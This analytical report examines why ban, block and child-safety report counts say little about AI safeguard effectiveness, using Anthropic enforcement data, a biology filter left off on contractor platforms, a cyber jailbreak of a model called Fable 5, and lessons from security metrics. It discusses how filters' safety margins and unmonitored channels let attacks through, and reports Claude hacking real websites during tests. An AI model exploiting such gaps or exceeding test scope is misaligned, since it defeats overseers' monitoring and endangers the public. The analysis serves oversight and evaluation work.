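A reseller that needs 5,000 working accounts, each lasting eight weeks, loses about 16,000 accounts to bans in half a year. If Anthropic bans accounts faster and each lasts only one week, the reseller loses 130,000. The number of bans rises eightfold, but the same reseller is still serving the same customers. Faster bans do some good because the reseller has to keep finding new cards and identities, but the total doesn't show how much that costs or whether it ever makes a reseller give up.

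Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, which this explanation doesn't easily explain. People who run thousands of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal each ban, so if such accounts made up the whole increase in bans, the number of appeals should have stayed about the same. Either resellers automate their appeals, or many of the extra bans hit people who cared about their accounts.

Identity checks may account for some of those people. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. An honest customer who missed the request could later produce the documents and win an appeal, which would also help explain the higher success rate. This is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't say how many bans came from these checks or when the checks began.

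A change in Anthropic's stated grounds for bans can't by itself explain the eightfold rise in bans after late 2025. In the figures for early 2025, the stated ground was a breach of the Usage Policy, which covers what people may do with Claude. Anthropic now also lists breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. This wider wording may have contributed to the doubling of bans in late 2025, but it was already in place when that half-year's total was only 1.45 million. Anthropic may have since begun to enforce the same rules more strictly.

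Better detection is a possible explanation, but hard to confirm or rule out, because Anthropic publishes no estimate of the share of violating accounts it catches. If that share doubled, the count would rise just as it would if violations doubled. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September 2026. That expansion could raise the total for the second half of the year, but it came too late to affect the 11.4 million.

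The published data therefore show that growth wasn't the only change, and that neither the new wording nor the expansion in August and September caused the jump. They aren't detailed enough to separate the effects of mass account creation, stricter enforcement and earlier improvements in detection. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic began finding resellers' accounts more quickly and the resellers kept replacing them. If so, much of the increase came from banning replacement accounts, and the number of people misusing Claude may have changed far less than the number of bans.

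### Child-safety reports and the change of unit

Anthropic's reports to NCMEC rose even more steeply than its bans. Most of these reports concern child sexual abuse material that users upload to Anthropic's own products, rather than to services that other companies build on Claude.

| Period | Published figure | Unit | Detection methods described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Matching with known material |
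| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Matching with known material |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Matching and classifiers |

Matching computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each uploaded image and compares it with a database of hashes from confirmed abuse material. It can't recognise an image that nobody has yet confirmed and added, but classifiers can, because they analyse the image's content.

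One of the last two rows counts pieces of content and the other counts reports, so the threefold difference between them doesn't establish a threefold rise. OpenAI explains that the two counts differ in its own figures because one report can contain several images, a company may report the same image again when it turns up in another account, and a company may send supplementary reports on a serious case.

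OpenAI publishes counts of both reports and pieces of content, and the ratio between them has changed. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. The increase was therefore 79-fold when measured in reports but 23-fold when measured in pieces. Anthropic's 15,079 reports would cover about 15,000 pieces at OpenAI's 2025 ratio and about 52,000 at its 2024 ratio.

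Anthropic now divides its figures by method. In the latest figures, matching produced 12,614 reports, the classifier for new material produced 2,018, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming. (These add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the published total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap.) The reports from matching alone are two and a half times the previous half-year's 5,005 pieces. A report based on a match should normally involve at least one image, so the new classifier and the change from counting pieces to counting reports probably can't explain the whole increase, and Anthropic seems to have reported more known material.

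The count could have risen without more users uploading such material, because Anthropic may have scanned more uploads and the databases keep growing. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its shared list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. A longer list produces more matches in the same set of uploads.

The earlier jump, from 613 to 5,005 pieces, is harder to interpret. Anthropic first mentioned classifiers when it reported the higher figure but didn't say how many of the pieces the classifiers had found, so they could account for most of the rise or very little of it.

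OpenAI's reports were still rising in 2026. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of the year, 69% more than a year earlier and more than eight times Anthropic's number. That ratio doesn't show which company's users are more dangerous, because OpenAI has said that it reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, and its products can generate images. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many users and uploads each company has.

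Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million accounts, while OpenAI's page gives no comparable total. Google publishes a company-wide count of its reports to NCMEC but doesn't separate those related to AI. It also describes particular threats, including attempts to copy its models through distillation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic bans more accounts than OpenAI or Google.

### Amazon's million reports

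Amazon's reports to NCMEC are a simpler case because Amazon was scanning training data, so the count can't have risen because it had more users or because its users behaved worse. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon's AI division made 30,759 reports in 2024. In 2025 it made 1,098,047, about 36 times as many. The rise must have come from the amount or type of data Amazon scanned, or from how loosely it matched images. Amazon hasn't published the number of files it scanned, so outsiders can't separate these causes.

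News coverage mistook 485,000 reports to NCMEC for a measure of AI-generated material, partly because companies tick the form's "Generative AI" box for different reasons. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied these reports, knew that some companies ticked it when an AI had made the image, and others when a user had asked an AI for one or when the company had found a known image in its training data. Amazon, which made 380,000 of the reports, ticked it for the last reason, but the reports lacked the details that would have made this clear. A press release for a US Senate bill cited one of the articles, from the New York Times.

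Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes a statement in which Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would contain too little information to act on. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026, after receiving such reports for more than a year.

Pfefferkorn was right that Amazon's reports showed no surge in AI-generated material, but NCMEC's annual figures, published later, don't support her conclusion that reports of such material were "very low-volume". NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Without Amazon's 1.1 million, the 2025 total is still about 400,000, six times the previous year's. More than 182,000 of these involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it.

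The 182,000 reports include failed attempts, and several reports can be about the same person, so the total is not a count of images or offenders. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, another 133,000 reports mentioned generative AI but contained too little information to show how anyone had used it. AI-related reports rose sharply in 2025 whether or not Amazon's are counted, but these figures can't show how much of the rise came from more abuse and how much from companies looking harder.

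In its letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) said it had since added filters that greatly reduce false positives. Its next annual count should therefore fall steeply, even if the web contains as much abuse material as before.

### An 85% fall in biology fallbacks

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, which cut fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. This was close to a natural experiment, because the classifier changed while the model and its users stayed the same. Anthropic measured the drop in its own testing, so a change in what users were asking probably doesn't explain it.

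The original classifier was extremely broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in its first days triggered a fallback. Anthropic did not consider such questions dangerous, but it had deliberately set the classifier to block a band of requests that were very likely harmless, which it calls a "safety margin".

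Suppose all biology requests are ranked from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and Anthropic wants to block those past a certain point. The classifier can only roughly estimate where a request falls, and attackers will try to make dangerous requests look more innocent than they are. If the filter started blocking exactly at the intended point, a slightly disguised request would get through. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary closer to the harmless end. This margin forces attackers to disguise their requests more heavily, but the filter also blocks every honest question that falls between the two points.

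The blocks inside the margin are false positives that the company chose to accept in order to catch the disguised requests, and they could easily make up most of the total. A high count may therefore come from a filter that is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and so blocks nearly everything.

Anthropic could have lowered the count by moving the boundary back with the same classifier, which would let more disguised requests through, or by training a more accurate classifier, so that a narrower margin gives the same protection. Anthropic says it did the latter. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail, and Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly go through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

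The 85% figure can't show whether protection survived. The following numbers are invented, and each row after the first is a possible result of the retraining:

| | Harmful or dual-use requests caught | Harmless requests caught | Total fallbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| After, with protection intact | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| After, with half the protection lost | 25 | 125 | 150 |

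Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. This is some evidence, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for either version, and "generally" could mean 90% or 99.9% of the time. When refusals fell under Constitutional Classifiers, by contrast, Anthropic published the results of human attacks on the old and new designs along with the refusal rates. The change to the rules also makes the two versions harder to compare. If Anthropic moved some topics from the blocked list to the allowed list, answers on those topics no longer count as misses, even though they still reach the same people.

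If protection did survive, the new classifier would still catch every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, and these could make up at most 15% of the old fallbacks. At least 85% of the requests that the launch version sent to a weaker model would therefore be ones that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer.

Even a better classifier will need some margin. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic says it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical areas of biology, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a poison. It concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. If it moves more researchers into such a programme, the number of fallbacks will drop again, this time because Anthropic knows who those users are.

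### What the figures support

These counts show that enforcement happens and on what scale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day and received about 2,200 appeals a day. At that volume, automated systems must be making nearly all the decisions.

Unless Anthropic reversed most of those bans out of leniency, it wrongly banned tens of thousands of Claude users in those six months. The true number is probably higher, since some wrongly banned users won't have appealed.

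Sudden changes are the most useful part of the series because outsiders can use them to decide what to ask. After the eightfold rise, the obvious questions are how many bans fell under each rule, how long the average account lasted before its ban, and how many banned accounts had replaced earlier ones. Anthropic could answer all three from its own records without helping anyone evade a ban. The number of reversals for each rule would also show whether the higher success rate came from identity checks or from a classifier that had started to make more mistakes.

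Anthropic's figures for investors are a better guide to what enforcement missed than its ban totals. According to EconoTimes, customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Ban totals count these cases as successes, even though a good deal of rule-breaking use had taken place before Anthropic restricted or closed the accounts.

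The estimate covers only the customers Anthropic has identified, and the company told investors it may change as monitoring uncovers more. It also measures money, so a reseller's heavy but harmless traffic adds far more to it than a few dangerous conversations on a cheap subscription.

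## Failures that the counts did not show

Anthropic's revenue estimate covers misuse on accounts the company was monitoring, but for eleven months one part of its service had neither biology filters nor logs.

### Traffic that never met the filter

AI developers pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then train on the results. Anthropic runs this work on what it calls human-feedback platforms. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that the company's biology filters had not covered these platforms.

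The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with blocking biology classifiers in May 2025, but that the classifiers did not run on the human-feedback platforms until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on those platforms. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached any review process.

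A block count would not have revealed this failure. When a working filter breaks completely, the block count can drop to zero and expose the problem, but these platforms had contributed no blocks since the classifiers first went live, so there was no drop to notice. Traffic from ordinary customers would also have kept the company-wide total well above zero. Someone would have needed a separate count for each channel and a reason to ask why one had always been zero. A block rate would probably have been no better, because exchanges that nobody logged would also be missing from the total traffic.

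The filter's own test results can't reveal this kind of gap either. If a share *c* of attacks arrives through channels that the filter covers, then:

*overall recall = c × r*

If a filter catches 95% of the attacks it screens but screens only 95% of all attacks, about 10% get through, nearly twice the 5% it missed in testing. If an attacker knows about a channel the filter doesn't screen and sends every attack through it, the filter catches none of them.

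Getting into that channel may not have been hard. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the lower tier of attackers it plans for. It also says an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to attack the model to find its weaknesses.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during those months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

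| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning fits OpenAI's argument that someone building a biological weapon would need help over many steps.

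The conclusion is probably right, but the check was least thorough where an attacker was most likely to be. An impostor hired as a red-teamer would have left transcripts that looked like red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of those 378. Even if all 30 were innocent, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Staff also had no reason to open transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag, so they would not have caught any that it missed.

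A large scan can also miss incidents in transcripts it does not cover. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* explains that this search missed a further set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

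In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) uses the July incidents to challenge Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. The company had not noticed the open internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look, so he asks, "are you sure you would notice?" The risk report still reassured him slightly, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to publish them all.

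Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from its models as very low, but did not consider the human-feedback platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk to low, and says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

A second failure occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an API key, a credential that gives software direct access to the models, and were using it for things outside their assigned work. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without blocking filters for biology. A published response time of 90 minutes would be accurate but would omit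 nearly all of the time the access was open.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The filter was off on the human-feedback platforms, but Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters were on, and Anthropic had set them to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and testers had found no universal jailbreak by the end of the month. However, the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported led to the model's removal from the market within three days.

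Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was soon in contact with White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The company had 90 minutes to act and had not been told earlier of a national security threat, according to a source familiar with Anthropic cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including many of Anthropic's employees. Since Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

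There is a reasonable case for the government's decision. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept users of the public product from those abilities, and someone had bypassed them in the first week. Officials could hardly have known within a few hours how much more the bypass would let people do.

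Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the bypass was narrow. The company's later tests of weaker models support his claim, since even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code in Amazon's report. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the researchers' findings warranted (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

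The disagreement is about what the method could have done with harder targets. Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker very little extra help, but not that the same method would have failed on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the method reached only into the filter's safety margin. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre's assessment is better evidence, because the centre belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

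A block count for those first days would have been high because the safety margin was wide. Amazon's successful requests would have appeared in the logs as ordinary coding help. After the repair, the broader new classifier would have raised the count.

Some of the new blocks may withhold nothing. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a user who tries Amazon's method today may get the same help from it, even though the log shows a block.

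Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" for the new classifier covers only attempts that use the specific technique in Amazon's report. If that technique made up 1% of all attacks on Fable 5, blocking every use of it would raise the filter's overall recall by at most one percentage point. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise this behaviour, so the figure shows that the repair worked, but not how well the classifier would block a new technique.

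### A scale for the severity of bypasses

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic scores each bypass on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
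| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
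| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization, the third, concerns expertise in handling language models. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the bypass exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair existed.

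Each severity level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, one critical bypass is as serious as 125 low ones, but every bypass, critical or low, would add one to a plain count of reported bypasses.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. A bypass that let a model do the same thing today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

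By Anthropic's findings, Amazon's bypass would also score zero for capability gain and so be rated CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale, although the government had responded by restricting the model. That rating depends on which tools the assessor uses for comparison, and it assumes the flaws in Amazon's report are a fair sample of what the method could reach. If every company uses its competitors as the baseline and ten models all leak the same ability, each company can also say that its own leak adds nothing, and none has a reason to fix it first.

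The moving baseline also affects block counts. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find flaws that other widely available models can't find, but it considers finding easier flaws low-risk and would mostly prefer to allow it. A block that was correct in July could therefore be a false positive by December if other companies released better models in between.

### Bans that came after the misuse

Account bans fail in a different way, by coming late. When Anthropic published its threat report in September 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported the company's statement that it had "blocked each of the malicious activities it identified". In several of these operations, Anthropic closed the accounts only after the harm was done, although "blocked" suggests that it stopped them beforehand.

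One criminal group in Anthropic's report stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. In another break-in, the group went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so even a daily review can easily come too late.

Banning accounts can also take time after an attack is detected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation that used Claude to do most of the hacking against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

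The number of bans also says little about the size of an operation, as four cases from the September report show:

| Operation | Accounts involved | What had already happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A French advertising agency's fake news sites | 1 | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, with few real readers |
| Fake political news for rural Bangladesh | 29, all used by one person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
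| Writers supplying Russian state media | 4 | Published articles and at least one confirmed broadcast |
| A hacktivist attacking European political groups | Customers' accounts, through stolen API keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and 12 to 26 GB of stolen data |

The Bangladeshi operation could add 29 to the ban total and the French one only 1, although the French one published far more. The hacktivist used only other people's API keys for a month, so the activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers. Cancelling a stolen key ends that access but may not add to the count of banned accounts.

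Some of these operations also met refusals, which would appear as successes in a count. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, an operator building an election-manipulation platform met several refusals, then negotiated milder wording and continued the work.

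Anthropic did ban several propaganda operations before they had found an audience. Propagandists often use Claude to plan a campaign and write its material, so Anthropic can see the operation before the public does. Most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. It is fair to count those bans as prevented harm, as long as someone has checked what each operation had achieved by then.

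Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse shows more of what users had done before they lost access. Guru and colleagues matched the accounts' activity to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and recorded 13,873 instances, an average of almost 17 per account. Two-thirds of the users had sought Claude's help to develop malware, and 54 had used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Some of these attempts may have failed, but when a ban follows this much activity, Claude has often given at least some help already.

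The most active accounts weren't necessarily the most dangerous. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27). The operator behind the espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike them, that operator had software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction, a difference that would not have shown up in a count of suspicious actions.

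The 832 accounts can't show how often bans come too late, because Anthropic chose only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Suppose it had banned 10,000 accounts for cyber misuse, 9,000 after a single request and 1,000 after weeks of activity. A study that needs detailed records would draw almost entirely on the 1,000, making late bans look normal when nine in ten were early. The sample also leaves out hackers whom Anthropic never caught, which could have the opposite effect and make detection look faster than it is.

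### From cases to frequencies

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. After the human-feedback gap, nobody can assume that a company's filters cover all of its traffic, and the September report rules out reading every ban as harm prevented. How common such failures are is a separate question, because the public sees only some of them:

*published failures = failures × share discovered × share disclosed*

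If a company had 25 failures, discovered 90% of them and disclosed 90% of those, it would publish about 20 cases. A company that had 2,000 failures, discovered 10% of them and disclosed 10% of those would also publish 20.

Both shares are unknown for Anthropic, and there are signs that neither is close to 100%. Outsiders uncovered the contractors' API key, the Central African operation and the Fable 5 bypass, and the fourth hacking incident came to light only because staff were preparing files for METR. As for disclosure, Anthropic blacked out one incident completely in its August risk report. It had asked a Claude model to review the draft. The Next Web reports that the model judged that this incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and that the company could have published an abstracted version.

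The notable cases Anthropic picked for the September report are also probably more serious than average misuse. A long list may mean that the company looks harder and admits more. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so it is unclear whether competitors have fewer failures or have found fewer.

Inferring safety from an absence of cases is just as hard. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models. Anthropic points out that safeguards greatly limit these models' use in cyberattacks, which may well be the reason. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months of enforcement the report covers.

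## What computer security learned from counting blocked attacks

Security teams were counting blocked viruses, junk mail and network probes long before AI models had filters, and some noticed early on that the counts proved little. Jaquith (2007) wrote *Security Metrics* because he thought security was one of the few areas of management without accepted measurement techniques. He criticised companies for treating the share of e-mail that a filter classed as spam as proof that the filter worked. He thought this share mainly showed the level of "pollution" in the mail. It rises when spammers send more, even if the filter hasn't improved.

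Jaquith preferred to measure the spam that got through or the genuine mail that the filter stopped. But a survey he cites found that far fewer organisations tracked either:

| Measure | Organisations that tracked it |
| --- | --- |
| Viruses and spyware detected in e-mail | 92% |
| Spam detected | 77% |
| Spam missed | 39% |
| Genuine mail wrongly marked as spam | 31% |

The top two figures come straight from the filter's records, but a company can learn about missed spam only if someone reports it or looks for it. The habit of counting what was blocked lasted until at least 2016, when Smith's conference slides, *Measuring Security*, listed "Virus infection attempts blocked" among the things not to measure, describing such numbers as easy to collect but hard to act on.

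Jaquith also describes a security chief at a Wall Street bank who had stopped 70,000 incoming viruses in a year but was prouder of having stopped 500 outgoing ones. Jaquith concludes that the bank's network was 140 times cleaner than the outside world. If the filter catches the same share of viruses in both directions, that share cancels out of the ratio, so the comparison depends less on recall than either count does. But the bank may have received much more mail than it sent. A virus the filter missed on its way in would probably also get past it on the way out, so the 500 may leave out the infections that mattered most.

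*What's the Score of the Game*, a post about web firewalls by the security company LevelBlue, compares vendors' reporting of block counts to answering "Who won the football match?" with the number of completed passes. It says customers should ask whether any attacks succeeded. LevelBlue and Jaquith both propose a "failure rate", which is the number of misses plus false positives, divided by the number of correct detections.

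That formula can be badly misleading. For the two invented systems with 10,000 blocks each, it gives about 1,020% for the low-attack system and 133% for the high-attack one. The low-attack system looks almost eight times worse because it has so many false positives, even though it lets through 100 attacks and the other lets through 10,980. A company therefore needs to report false positives and missed attacks separately.

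### "Millions of attacks a day"

In March 2012, U.S. News & World Report wrote that America's nuclear weapons complex faced up to 10 million cyberattacks a day. The number came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which later helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. The agency's spokesman had used the term "security significant cyber security events". Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told the magazine that automated programs scanning the internet for weaknesses had inflated the total.

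A scanning program tries to connect to each internet address on a long list, often without anyone having chosen the target. If an organisation owns 65,536 addresses and a scanner tries ten kinds of connection on each, one pass produces about 655,000 attempts, and 16 passes in a day produce more than 10 million. An organisation with twice as many addresses would record twice as many "attacks" from the same scanner.

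Most such probes find nothing an attacker can use. Security teams have reason to watch them, because a few find a machine that someone forgot to update, and a scan can be the first step of a break-in. But the total mostly reflects the size of the network and the amount of scanning on the internet.

The spokesman added that fewer than one in 10,000 of the events were successful attacks. At 10 million events a day, there could have been anywhere from none to almost 1,000 successful attacks a day.

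CircleID's *misleading spam data* gives an example small enough to follow item by item. Over four hours, a mail server recorded 208 attempts to send mail to one address:

| What happened | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Server rejected a blacklisted sender | 172 |
| Server turned an unfamiliar sender away temporarily | 25 |
| Server rejected a sender whose domain did not exist | 6 |
| Server delivered bulk mail or phishing | 3 |
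| Server delivered genuine mail | 2 |

One of the three bulk or phishing messages was probably mail the user had asked for. Spam therefore made up 40% of what the user received, or 99% of the traffic if every attempt except the two genuine messages counts as spam. The higher figure is doubtful because some of the 25 temporary refusals could have been first attempts to deliver legitimate mail. A server temporarily refuses unfamiliar senders because genuine ones usually try again.

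A better defence can also reduce the number of blocks recorded. Cloudmark's *Lies, Damn Lies and Spam Statistics* explains that when a mail server refuses connections from blacklisted addresses, nobody can say how many spam messages it stopped, because the messages never arrive. Account bans have the same effect on counts from AI filters. A banned user who stays away sends no more requests for the filter to block, so a successful ban lowers the count of blocked requests.

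### Implementation, effectiveness and impact

In a bulletin on security metrics, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2010) distinguished leading indicators, which change before security does, from lagging indicators, which change afterwards. It gave the number of viruses detected as an example of a count that is hard to place in either group, and warned that mistaking a lagging indicator for a leading one can cause serious problems.

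NIST's current guide, by Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024), in *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, sorts measures into four types. The examples in the last column apply the scheme to an AI filter:

| Type | What it measures | Example for an AI filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implementation | Whether the organisation has put a protection in place | Share of traffic that passes through the filter |
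| Effectiveness | How well the protection works and whether it achieves its purpose | Share of attacks that the filter catches |
| Efficiency | How quickly the protection gives useful feedback and people fix problems | Time from the discovery of a bypass to its repair |
| Impact | What security does for the organisation's mission, including costs and public trust | Reduction in losses from AI-assisted fraud |

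A block count is best understood as weak evidence of implementation. It shows that a filter is running somewhere, but not that it covers all traffic. A proper implementation measure, such as the share of traffic that passes through the filter, would have exposed the gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where the biology filter covered no traffic for eleven months. Schroeder and colleagues say that organisations never fully retire implementation measures, even after they move on to the other types. Companies that offer block counts as proof of safety are using them as measures of effectiveness or impact, which would require knowing what got through and what harm followed.

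The guide also warns against using accurate numbers that are unrelated to the goal. For an organisation that mainly wants to keep its public website available, the average number of port scans per day (attempts to find open connections on its machines) may be correct and informative but still irrelevant. Similarly, a manager who wants to know how quickly flaws are repaired learns more from the average time taken to fix a known flaw than from the number of flaws fixed in a year.

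However, the guide's own list of useful indicators includes the false-positive rate but not the miss rate. The closest substitute is the average time a problem exists before someone finds it, and that average cannot include problems no one has found.

Its definition of the false-positive rate can also cause confusion, because it divides false alarms by all alarms, while most researchers who test filters divide them by all harmless items. For the low-attack system, the first method gives 91% and the second 0.91%. Two honest companies could therefore publish false-positive rates for the same filter that differ a hundredfold.

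Effectiveness is hard to measure well, even for people who know these distinctions. Flater (2018), in *Bad security metrics*, says it is generally accepted that few security metrics predict outcomes well enough for how people use them. Pfleeger and Cunningham (2010), in *Why Measuring Security Is Hard*, investigated why organisations struggle to show whether their spending makes systems safer. Workshop slides in Softex's *Software Quality in a Business Context* (2009) list nine difficulties with measuring security, including "The adversary changes the environment."

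A steel beam that held a load yesterday will probably hold the same load tomorrow. As the security expert Paul Rosenzweig points out in R Street Institute's *More of an Art Than a Science*, "Steel doesn't have an enemy". But a filter that blocked yesterday's attacks may face an attacker who has since studied it.

### Claims that observation cannot refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that no observation can prove a system secure, because the attack that breaks it may not have happened yet. A successful attack can disprove the claim that a system is secure, but nothing can disprove the claim that it is insecure, which is a problem when people use that claim to justify security measures.

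Let *Y* be the set of systems that will never suffer a successful attack, and *X* the set of systems that use some protective measure. There are two claims someone might make about the measure:

- The measure is sufficient for security, so every system in *X* is also in *Y*. A single successful attack on a protected system refutes this.
- The measure is necessary for security, so every system in *Y* is also in *X*. To refute this, someone would have to find an unprotected system that will never be attacked successfully, and nobody can observe that.

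Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. His experience doesn't refute the claim that a longer password is necessary, since someone could still guess it.

Even the claim that a measure improves security is hard to disprove. If protected and unprotected groups do equally well, a defender of the measure has three plausible explanations. The measure may be a backup that helps only when other defenses fail. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or attacks may be so rare (Axelsson's point about base rates) that the study was too small to detect a benefit. Each explanation is sometimes right, but a defender can use them together to dismiss any evidence against a useless measure.

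Herley concludes that security advice only accumulates, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. Some of the resulting advice is impossible to follow. He cites a calculation that a person with 100 accounts and a different, moderately strong random password for each would have to remember the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

An auditor with the logs could check a claim like "We blocked 10,000 requests," so the count itself is falsifiable. Herley's objection applies to the usual inference from the count, that users would come to harm without the filter. A company can take a high count as a sign that there were many threats, a falling count as a sign that the filter deters attackers, and a low count as a sign that constant vigilance is working. If the company would treat any possible count as support, the count can't be evidence for the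 filter.

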